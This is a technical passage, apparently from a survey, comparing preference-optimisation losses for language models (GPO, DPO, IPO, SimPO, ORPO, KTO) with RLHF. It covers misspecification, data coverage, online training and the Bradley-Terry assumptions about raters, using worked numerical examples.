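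At a scaled gap of 5, the logistic loss still pushes the responses apart, but very weakly. The hinge loss has no effect once the gap reaches 1, while the squared loss acts strongly to shrink a gap of 5.

Training starts at the reference policy, where every gap is zero. GPO therefore requires f'(0) < 0, so that the first step favours the winner. If f is convex, the same condition makes the fit favour the response that most raters prefer, a property statisticians call Bayes consistency. If a share p of raters prefer y, the average loss on the pair is p f(z) + (1 − p) f(−z), and its slope at zero is (2p − 1) f'(0). When p is above a half, that slope is negative, so the minimum lies at a positive z.

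The guarantee applies to a classifier that can treat each pair separately, whereas a policy has only one log-ratio per response. Three of the five raters prefer A to B, yet the logistic and squared losses both rank B above A. The hinge loss ties them. With τ = 1 and both μ and the reference policy uniform, its best policy gives A and B a probability of 0.42 each and C 0.16. The choice of f can therefore change the ranking when no rewards reproduce the preferences exactly.

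The shape of f at large positive z determines how far the policy moves on a preference that no record contradicts. Tang and colleagues reran the first three-response simulation from the IPO paper with all six losses. At τ = 1, the exponential and Savage losses led the policy to give the top response every time, as DPO does, while the hinge and truncated quadratic losses kept it closer to the reference, as IPO does. When raters disagree about a pair, all six losses have a finite best gap, so they differ only in how far they move the policy. A developer who wants DPO to restrain the policy as much as IPO does must then choose a higher τ.

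*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives another argument for losses that aim at a definite gap. According to the paper, a loss needs a built-in margin to be consistent for a limited class of models, which guarantees that lowering the loss also brings ranking errors close to the lowest the class allows. The paper attributes IPO's robustness in practice to the margin already in its squared loss.

### The penalty that an offline loss applies

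An offline method trains on a fixed dataset and generates no new responses. A GPO loss contains no explicit KL term, so any restraint must come from the curvature of f. While the gap is small,

f(τh) ≈ f(0) + f'(0) τh + ½ f''(0) τ²h².

The term in h rewards a gap in the winner's favour, and the term in h² penalises a gap in either direction. The ratio f''(0)/|f'(0)| measures how strong the penalty is relative to the reward. It is 1 for the squared, exponential and truncated quadratic losses and 0.5 for the logistic and Savage losses. Therefore, early in training, DPO behaves like the squared loss in the table with half the KL weight. The approximation is not useful for the hinge loss, which is a straight line around zero.

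The h² penalty and the KL divergence are both zero at the reference policy, but the offline h² penalty averages over pairs in the dataset, while the KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues show that if the pairs came from the current policy, a training step on the h² penalty would move the policy in the same direction as a step on the KL divergence. With fixed data, the KL divergence can rise while the h² penalty stays at zero. For example, if there are three possible responses, raters saw only A and B, and the reference policy is uniform, training might move the policy's probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The gap between A and B is still zero, so the h² penalty is too, but the KL divergence has risen to 0.70.

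The paper's counterexample uses continuous distributions. The reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves, and training can only shift the whole mixture left or right. Both penalties reach zero when the shift is zero, but the offline penalty also has low points at large shifts, where an optimiser could get stuck.

Tang and colleagues then tracked the offline penalty and the KL divergence while training a summarisation model. With a large τ, the two rose together, the penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32. Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying much more, but each grew about a hundredfold, so the difference is mainly one of scale. With a small τ, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL divergence poorly. Offline training therefore seems to control the KL divergence best when the policy stays near the reference anyway.

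### The GPO experiments

To compare the six losses, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its preferences as ground truth. They used it to relabel the dataset, then trained much smaller policies on the new labels with each loss, at a range of values of τ and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000, they used the same preference model to compare each policy's summaries on 256 prompts with those of a strong fixed opponent.

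For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The six curves peaked at similar win rates and KL divergences, so any of the losses could reach about the same result with a suitable τ and stopping point. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a τ of about 1 and most of the others at about 10, though the paper elsewhere puts the best value for the logistic loss near 1. At high τ, the squared and truncated quadratic losses also kept the KL divergence lowest, followed by the hinge loss. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses let it grow the most. This order matches the tails of the losses better than their curvature at zero, since the exponential and squared losses have the same ratio at zero but are at opposite ends of the order.

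A second experiment used the original human labels for training and a prompted PaLM 2 model to judge 2,000 summaries. Nearly all the losses did best with τ between 0.1 and 1, and they performed about equally when the judge compared them directly. The first experiment's differences in the best τ for each loss did not clearly reappear, so they are less certain than the finding that the losses reach similar peak performance. Both experiments tested only summarisation.

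### GPO is not ΨPO

ΨPO varies the objective that the policy maximises, whereas GPO varies the loss on the records. The formula that Raheja and Pochhi call ΨPO is the GPO formula with Ψ in place of f. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) gives the original definition of ΨPO.

The ΨPO and GPO families both include IPO, which results from choosing the identity function in ΨPO or the squared loss in GPO. DPO is always GPO with the logistic loss, but it matches ΨPO with the log-odds function only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

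### SimPO, ORPO and KTO

Three popular methods from 2024 change more than the curve. SimPO (simple preference optimisation), by Meng, Xia and Chen, keeps the pairs and the logistic loss but drops the reference policy. A response's score is its average log-probability per token, and the loss is

−log σ(β × (score of winner − score of loser) − γ).

Here β is only a scale factor, since there is no KL penalty for it to weight. The loss averages log-probability over tokens because a long response has a much lower total probability than a short one. In DPO, the reference policy largely cancels this difference. The loss also subtracts the margin γ from the winner's lead, so a lead of exactly γ counts as a tie.

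Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that DPO also has a margin. Its loss depends on τ log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) minus the same expression for the reference policy, so the reference sets a separate margin for every pair. If the reference model already favoured the winner, the trained policy has to favour it even more. SimPO instead uses the same margin γ for all pairs.

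Like DPO, SimPO trains only the gap between the winner and the loser, so the winner's own probability can fall. If training cuts the winner's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the loser's from 0.10 to 0.01, the log-probability gap widens by 1.61, even though the model now gives the preferred response half as often. Afanasyev and Iov report that this can make a model unlearn good responses, and their method adds a term that directly raises the winner's probability.

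ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), by Hong, Lee and Thorne, adds an ordinary supervised loss on the winner to a logistic loss on the difference in log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), between winner and loser. It keeps the pairwise comparison but drops the reference policy and the separate supervised fine-tuning stage. The supervised term keeps the model close to fluent text.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, drops the pairs. Each record is one response with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, write its loss for a desirable response as

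λ × (1 − σ(τ × (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z₀))),

with the sign inside σ reversed for an undesirable one. The weight λ can differ between the two labels, which helps when one is rare. The reference point z₀ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference, so KTO compares each response with a general baseline where DPO compares it with a rival. It keeps the log-ratio and the reference policy but has no preference probability p(y ≻ y'). Developers can split pairs into single labels to use KTO, but then a good response that lost to a better one counts as undesirable.

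### How much the choice of loss matters after tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, is the most careful comparison. They gave eight methods the same supervised starting point and tuned each over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. On ArenaHard, a harder benchmark of general requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with DPO, 19.1% with IPO, 20.9% with ORPO and 21.5% with SimPO, plus or minus about two points.

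The other four methods are pointwise, meaning they push each response's score up or down without regard to the gap between the two scores. KTO, which was not tested, also works this way. The four pointwise methods scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise separated the scores most. Results with the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

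Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that training in a single stage hurt ORPO's performance. Adding a separate supervised stage and removing the supervised term from the loss raised its ArenaHard score from 8.4% to 15.3% in a smaller-data setting, close to DPO's 17.5%.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on pairs of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems, the hinge loss 49.9%, KTO 50.5% and IPO 52.4%. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple tests. Li puts the effect of the loss at about one percentage point. This estimate is probably too confident, because even ORPO's gain of 4.1 points was not significant after the correction, so the experiment could have missed gains well above one point.

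SimPO was the only significant outlier, at 38.2%, possibly because of its settings. Li used default settings for every method, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With these values, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5 to reach the margin, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable on average. Liao and colleagues used β = 2 when they tested SimPO's sensitivity to γ. But SimPO with Li's settings was the best method at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%, so poor settings can't be the only reason. Li attributes part of that reversal to better-formatted answers.

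Liao and colleagues report much larger differences, even though they tuned every method. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general requests and corrects for length, their Llama 3 8B Instruct model scored 26.9% with SLiC, 33.1% with KTO, 35.6% with IPO, 40.3% with DPO and 44.7% with SimPO. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the same models all scored between 8.0 and 8.3 out of 10. Liao and colleagues were promoting their own method and may have given it more attention than its rivals. They also found DPO very sensitive to τ, and some values left a Mistral model worse on MT-Bench than before preference training.

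These results suggest that the shape of f matters less than the tuning of τ. SimPO has the strongest evidence of a real advantage, since it beat DPO in all four of Liao and colleagues' settings and in Li's largest model. But it also changes the score and removes the reference policy, so its results are weak evidence about f. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading models.

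The training data can matter far more than any of these choices. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences about Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, where DPO, KTO and ORPO won between 35% and 51% of comparisons with the human-written summaries. When they instead trained on news articles, with a larger model's summaries as the preferred responses, the three methods won between 78% and 83%. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries, without a preference loss, also reached 83%. The models trained this way produced much less varied summaries.

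## When RLHF and DPO stop agreeing

RLHF and DPO have the same best policy if the policy can express every distribution, the supply of comparisons is unlimited and the comparisons cover every response. Real training meets none of these conditions. Even if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two methods can reach different policies, and DPO can leave a model worse than it was before training.

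### Policies that cannot express the true reward

A language model has billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses is vastly larger, so training can't set each response's probability separately. DPO uses τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as its reward, so a limit on the policies also limits the rewards DPO can express.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward lies outside those limits. Suppose that raters prefer one response of a pair with probability p and the policy predicts q. The average DPO loss on the pair equals the KL divergence between these two predictions, plus a term that depends only on p. Training can change only the divergence, so DPO chooses the expressible reward that minimises

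Σ n(y, y') × KL(p(y ≻ y') || q(y ≻ y')), summing over all pairs,

where n(y, y') is the number of times raters compared the pair. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that its policy class can express. If the true reward is in that set, the sum can reach zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs best and accepts larger errors on the rest.

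The paper's smallest example has three responses, D, E and F, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for D, e^(−θ) for E and 1 for F. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0). Raters prefer E to both D and F, which favors a negative θ, but they also prefer D to F, which favors a positive one. If most of the comparisons are between D and F, DPO raises the probability of D and lowers that of E, the best response.

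| Method and comparisons | θ | D | E | F | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 50 of D–F, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| IPO, same comparisons | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| AuxDPO, same comparisons | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| DPO, 10 of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

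The last row is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective at τ = 1, and the other rows are the paper's simulation results at the same τ. The reference policy has an average reward of 1, so DPO with the lopsided comparisons makes the model worse. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the example already uses the exact preference probabilities. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fall below the reference, since staying at the reference is always an option.

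The proposed correction, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that many reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. When τ is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and adding a number δ(y) to each reward leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged as long as

Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. AuxDPO adds such a δ to DPO's implicit reward and trains it together with the policy. In the example, the condition requires D and E to have the same δ. The true rewards 1, 2 and 0 then split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, plus a δ of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The fit is now perfect, so the counts stop mattering, and AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 with either set of comparisons.

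That answer is still only half as far from the reference as the exact optimum is, because τ = 1 is not large enough to make the approximation accurate. Gopalan and colleagues also write that AuxDPO keeps the correct order of the responses, but AuxDPO puts F above D, as does every policy in this class that favours E.

For language models, AuxDPO adds two trainable numbers per record and enforces the condition approximately within each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions directly, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when they trained only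 a small part of the network, as the theory predicts. But exam questions are an indirect test of whether a model has learned general preferences, and the extra parameters could have helped for other reasons. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much GPU memory.

### When the reward model or the policy is the weaker part

RLHF uses a reward model as well as a policy, and either may be too limited for its task. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) explain whether RLHF or DPO performs better in each case. They score both methods by the RLHF objective under the true reward and at first assume unlimited data.

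| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Tie |
| No | No, and one is more limited than the other | Either can win |

The one-parameter policy above also shows how RLHF can outperform DPO. Let D and E both have reward 1 and F reward 0. The preference for D over F pushes θ up, the equally strong preference for E over F pushes it down, and DPO stays at the uniform policy for every τ. RLHF instead uses the average reward, which rises if the policy moves far enough in either direction, because both moves make F rare. At τ = 0.1, the best RLHF policy gives one of the two good responses more than 99.9% of the time. Its KL-penalised objective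 is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the uniform policy.

If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, the result reverses. A reward model that must place F exactly midway between D and E gives all three the same reward, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO with an unrestricted policy splits almost all its answers between D and E and reaches an objective of 0.96.

When the reward model and the policy have the same limits, RLHF and DPO fit the same set of rewards to the same comparisons, so they perform equally well. Shi, Song and colleagues give an example of this case in which online DPO, which collects new comparisons between the current policy's responses, can beat both standard methods. But when the reward model is accurate and only the policy is limited, online DPO never beats RLHF. In one such example, it does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme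 designed to bring its loss close to the RLHF objective.

A limited policy is probably the more common problem when the two networks are similar in size. The reward model only has to judge a finished response, while the policy has to choose each token based on how good the likely continuations are, which depends on both the reference model and the reward. This may be why a small reward model can be good enough for a large policy. InstructGPT, for example, combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

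Shi, Song and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with a public dataset of safety preferences. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Across three random seeds, RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also lost when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the more limited of the two. These results match the table, though freezing layers is a cruder restriction than a developer would choose.

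### How many comparisons each method needs

Even when both models are flexible enough, they have to learn from a limited number of comparisons. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for simple models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities depend in the same way on d_P features. With n comparisons, estimation error lowers average reward by about √(d_R/n) for RLHF and about d_P/(τn) for DPO. DPO's error shrinks faster as n grows, but a small τ magnifies it.

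Both methods also lose some reward to the KL penalty, so τ can't be too large. With τ set near √(d_P/n), DPO's error is about √(d_P/n), and the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. When the reward model can't express the true reward, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's corresponding error can shrink if the developer lowers τ as data accumulate.

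Shi, Song and colleagues found a gap even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features, d, and both are expressive enough for the task. In their task, each response has two tokens, and only k of the d features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity with an estimator that caps the number of features used, and its squared error then shrinks roughly as k log d/n. The policy's choice of first token must account for the second, which brings in the reference model and makes nearly all the features matter. DPO's error therefore shrinks no faster than d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, the errors are about 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO.

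This proof matters less in practice than it first appears. The lower limit on DPO's error holds only when n is at least about d², which here is a million comparisons. For an efficiently computable estimator, the guarantee is only √(k log d/n), or 0.008 at a million comparisons, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The proven advantage therefore depends on an estimator that is hard to compute. In the paper's experiments, though, ordinary reward models also learned more from small datasets. Shi, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO, and the reward model pulled ahead as the number of comparisons fell.

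In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (October 2026) combine these limits in a single bound on DPO's excess loss. The bound has one part for limited model capacity, one for finite data and one for raters who don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The last part is zero if raters do fit that model. Wills and colleagues also prove that, for a standard type of neural network, greater capacity can make the first part as small as desired. The bound applies only to the loss on pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, so it doesn't show how the model treats other responses.

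### Responses that nobody compared

The earlier examples with an unseen third response showed that an offline loss doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside the dataset. The reward model in RLHF may also misjudge such responses, but the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, including responses no rater has seen.

Coverage is how well the data distribution represents the responses a policy might give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO needs a strong form called global coverage, which means that, for some constant C, no policy in the class gives any response more than C times its reference probability. A uniform reference over three responses meets this condition with C = 3. For a language model, C could be extremely large, because the reference gives most possible responses almost no probability and training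 could in principle make any of them common.

Good coverage still doesn't guarantee a good result. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO lowers the probability of the best response in their example even though C = 3. Raters in that example saw every response, but they compared one pair ten times as often as the others. A developer with a restricted policy therefore has to consider both which responses appear in the data and how often raters compare each pair.

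### Sampling from the current policy

Online, or on-policy, training collects new comparisons as the model changes. In online DPO, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a rater judges them, the developer runs DPO on the new batch, and the cycle repeats. The rater is usually an AI judge, because people are too slow and expensive.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why on-policy preference learning can need far less data. If the first batch is large enough, it moves the policy closer to the best one. The new policy's responses are then more informative about the remaining errors, so the next batch of the same size improves the policy more.

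This result concerns policies with a limited number of adjustable weights. Let ε be the error allowed in those weights and R the greatest possible distance from the reference to the best policy. C now measures how poorly responses from policies within that distance represent the variation that matters under the best policy. It equals 1 if they represent it perfectly and can grow exponentially with R. In the worst case, offline training needs about C/ε² comparisons. Online DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). Ignoring constants, if C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 comparisons and online DPO needs about 3,900.

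The comparison assumes that the best policy is within the class and that the rater's choices follow the true preference probabilities exactly. With a biased AI judge, online training would converge to the judge's preferences. Both methods, even the online one, need about C comparisons before they learn much, because sampling rarely finds a good response if the reference model almost never produces one. Kim and colleagues therefore propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution chosen to be as informative as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on C, but designing that distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

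Online training also requires choosing a reference policy for later rounds. Some methods use the policy from the previous round. Kim and colleagues show that this compounds the effect of the reward. After K rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/τ), as if the KL weight had been τ/K, and as K grows, it converges to giving only the highest-reward response. Keeping the original reference avoids this. In their language-model experiments, online DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

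### Whether trained models rank pairs as their data do

A natural check on preference training is whether the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of pairs that pass this check the ranking accuracy. Most of the preference-trained models tested in the paper scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset with several raters per pair, four well-known models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored only 40% to 42%. The scores were low partly because raters often prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. Averaging the log-probability over tokens raised the four models' scores to 53% or 54%.

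Perfect training would not always give 100% accuracy either. If a share p of raters prefer the winner, the best gap is log(p/(1 − p))/τ, which multiplies the winner's probability relative to the loser's by (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ). With p = 0.8 and τ = 1, that is a factor of 4, so the loser stays ahead if the reference model made it more than 4 times as probable as the winner. With τ = 0.1, the factor is about a million. Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated the accuracy that each of the four models would have at this optimum for a range of τ. The median was between 93% and 99%, more than 50 percentage points above what the models achieved.

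To see where training fell short, researchers in one study used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They reported that when Pythia's validation loss reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

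The form of the DPO loss makes it hard to reverse the reference model's ranking of a pair. If the reference model gives the loser a log-probability higher than the winner's by c, the order changes only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(τc). Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With τ = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.31 if c = 10, but to 0.007 if c = 50. Long responses can easily differ by that much, because log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. DPO may therefore stop far from the optimum it shares with RLHF, even on its own training pairs.

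A low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worse. During DPO training of the Pythia model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, even though the test loss was still improving. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest that pushing the gaps too far damages the model's general ability to write.

The later theory by Wills and colleagues uses a measure closer to what DPO trains. Their contextual preference accuracy is the share of judgements for which the policy makes the preferred response more probable, relative to the other, than the reference model does. If the reference model makes the other response 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one, and training reduces this to 10 times, the pair counts as correct by this measure but wrong by ranking accuracy. Wills and colleagues prove that contextual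 accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.005 thus guarantees an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best. The 2024 result is therefore compatible with DPO having learned the direction of most preferences. But a model generates text from its probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference, and a response that has become 100 times more likely may still be very unlikely.

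### Clipping the DPO margin

Training on a fixed dataset several times lets a DPO policy drift further and further from the reference. PPO limits drift by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) adapts this idea to offline comparisons in a method called P²O.

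At the start of each round, P²O saves a copy of the policy, π_old. It multiplies each response's implicit reward, τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), by the ratio π(y)/π_old(y), then subtracts the loser's result from the winner's. It repeats the calculation with both ratios clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and puts the smaller difference into the DPO loss. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy near the original reference. A second version, PKTO, applies the same clipping to KTO.

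Liu and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B, with three preference datasets. They report that preference accuracy matched or exceeded that of DPO and KTO, with much less KL growth when they reused the data.

The clipping is weaker than in PPO. PPO multiplies the ratio by a fixed number, so a response stops influencing training once its ratio passes the limit. P²O multiplies the ratio by an implicit reward that itself depends on the policy, so the loss as written can keep widening the gap after the ratio reaches its limit. An optional rule ends the round early if the ratios drift too far. The paper's bound on the KL divergence from π_old, about 0.05 for ε = 0.2, assumes that the ratios stay within the limits, but they are checked only for responses in the dataset, so probability can still move among responses that no rater has compared. The KL penalty would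 discourage this if it used responses drawn from the current policy, but P²O is designed to work without generating any.

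## What a single score assumes about raters

The Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), combines several assumptions about raters. A developer can test most of them separately, and a group of raters can satisfy some while violating others.

### Stable probabilities and independent judgements

Bradley-Terry requires each pair of responses to have a fixed preference probability, so p(A ≻ B) + p(B ≻ A) must equal 1 whichever response the rater sees first. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, point out that the model can't capture home advantage in sport, where a team's chance of winning depends on where it plays. Raters would show a similar effect if they tended to prefer whichever response appears first, which a developer can check by showing the same pairs in both orders. The probability must also stay the same whatever other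 responses are on the screen, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. This matters when raters rank a whole list.

The judgements must also be independent, so that the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its records. Reward-model training and DPO both rely on this when they add up one loss term per record. Suppose three raters, drawn independently from the three-rater cycle, each judge a different pair. The probability that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If one rater judges all three pairs, the probability is zero, because each rater's ranking is consistent.

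Pairs taken from one ranking are not independent either. If all rankings of three responses are equally likely, A beats B half the time and beats C half the time, but it beats both with probability 1/3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4, an error that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) warns against. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, calls models with dependence more realistic. Dependence leaves the preference probability of each pair unchanged, but it makes a dataset look more informative than it is, because all the records from one ranking come from the same person on the same occasion.

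### From consistent majorities to Bradley-Terry

The other claims concern how preferences for different pairs relate to each other. They are stated for three responses, labeled A, B and C so that at least half of raters prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest, and each claim implies all those above it. The last column gives values of p(A ≻ B), p(B ≻ C) and p(A ≻ C), in that order, that satisfy that row's claim but not the next.

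| Claim | Formula | Satisfies this claim but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity: majorities do not cycle | p(A ≻ C) ≥ 1/2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | p(A ≻ C) ≥ the smaller of p(A ≻ B) and p(B ≻ C) | 0.6, 1, 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity: preference strengthens along a chain | p(A ≻ C) ≥ the larger of p(A ≻ B) and p(B ≻ C) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
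| Scores on one scale | p(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')) for some strictly increasing function F | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Bradley-Terry: log-odds add up | log-odds of p(A ≻ C) = log-odds of p(A ≻ B) + log-odds of p(B ≻ C) | 0.6, 0.67, 0.75, from raters with different rankings |
| One reward function for every rater | p_i(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')) for each rater i | |

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gives the same order up to Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry implies strong transitivity because, when A has a higher reward than B and B has a higher reward than C, the reward difference between A and C is at least as large as the difference between A and B or between B and C, and σ rises with the difference.

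The shape of the curve F usually makes little difference. Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution, while Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry predicts that 94.1% prefer A to C and Thurstone's model predicts 95.4%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually give very similar fits.

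A more serious problem arises when the responses do not fit on one scale at all. The five-rater group, shown in the second row of the table, satisfies moderate but not strong transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains the intuition behind strong transitivity: if A is better than B, A should do at least as well as B against any third response. In the five-rater group, a majority prefers A to B, yet B does better than A against C. Changing F would not help, because B and C would still need equal scores even though everyone prefers B to C.

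Weaker assumptions are less likely to be wrong, but they reveal less about pairs that nobody has compared. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, weak transitivity implies only that p(A ≻ C) is between 0.5 and 1. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* notes that under weak or moderate transitivity alone, no method can consistently estimate the preference probabilities in the worst case.

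### The loop test

If log-odds add up, then for any three responses whose preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1,

p(A ≻ B) p(B ≻ C) p(C ≻ A) = p(B ≻ A) p(C ≻ B) p(A ≻ C).

The left side is the probability that three independent judgements form a loop in one direction, and the right side is the probability of the opposite loop. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good used an equivalent condition in 1955 to derive the Bradley-Terry model.

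Conversely, if every three responses pass the test, suitable rewards exist. A developer can construct them by giving C a reward of 0 and every other response a reward equal to its log-odds of beating C. Passing the test means that the log-odds of A beating B equal the log-odds of A beating C plus the log-odds of C beating B, which is r(A) − r(B).

In the three-rater cycle, the products are 8/27 and 1/27, so the preferences fail the test. In the five-rater group, the products are 0.24 and 0. One of that group's preference probabilities is 1, and the test requires probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If that probability were 0.99, the products would still be far apart, at 0.238 and 0.002. The range matters because two products of 0 can match even when no finite rewards fit the preferences. If every rater ranks A over B over C, both products are 0, yet no finite rewards give a preference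 probability of 1.

The five-rater group fails the loop test even though its majorities rank A over B over C without a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't, and notes that preferences with a cyclic part can still be transitive.

Many preference datasets can't reveal such a failure. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that when raters have compared only some of the pairs, a reward fits their preference probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no loops, so some reward will always fit it, provided that none of the probabilities is 0 or 1. A test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, comparisons of all the pairs and enough judgements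 to separate a true difference from noise. Makur and Singh developed a formal test. When raters compare every pair among n responses k times, the smallest departure from Bradley-Terry that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the judgements per pair halves it.

Raters who agree about what is good can still produce preferences that fail the loop test. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair equal the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention raters give to that pair, plus any default tendency. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone, but the difference between B and C is easy to see and the merits of A are hard to notice. With one of Xing's settings, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Every majority is right, yet the preference probabilities are similar to those of the five-rater group and fail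 the test.

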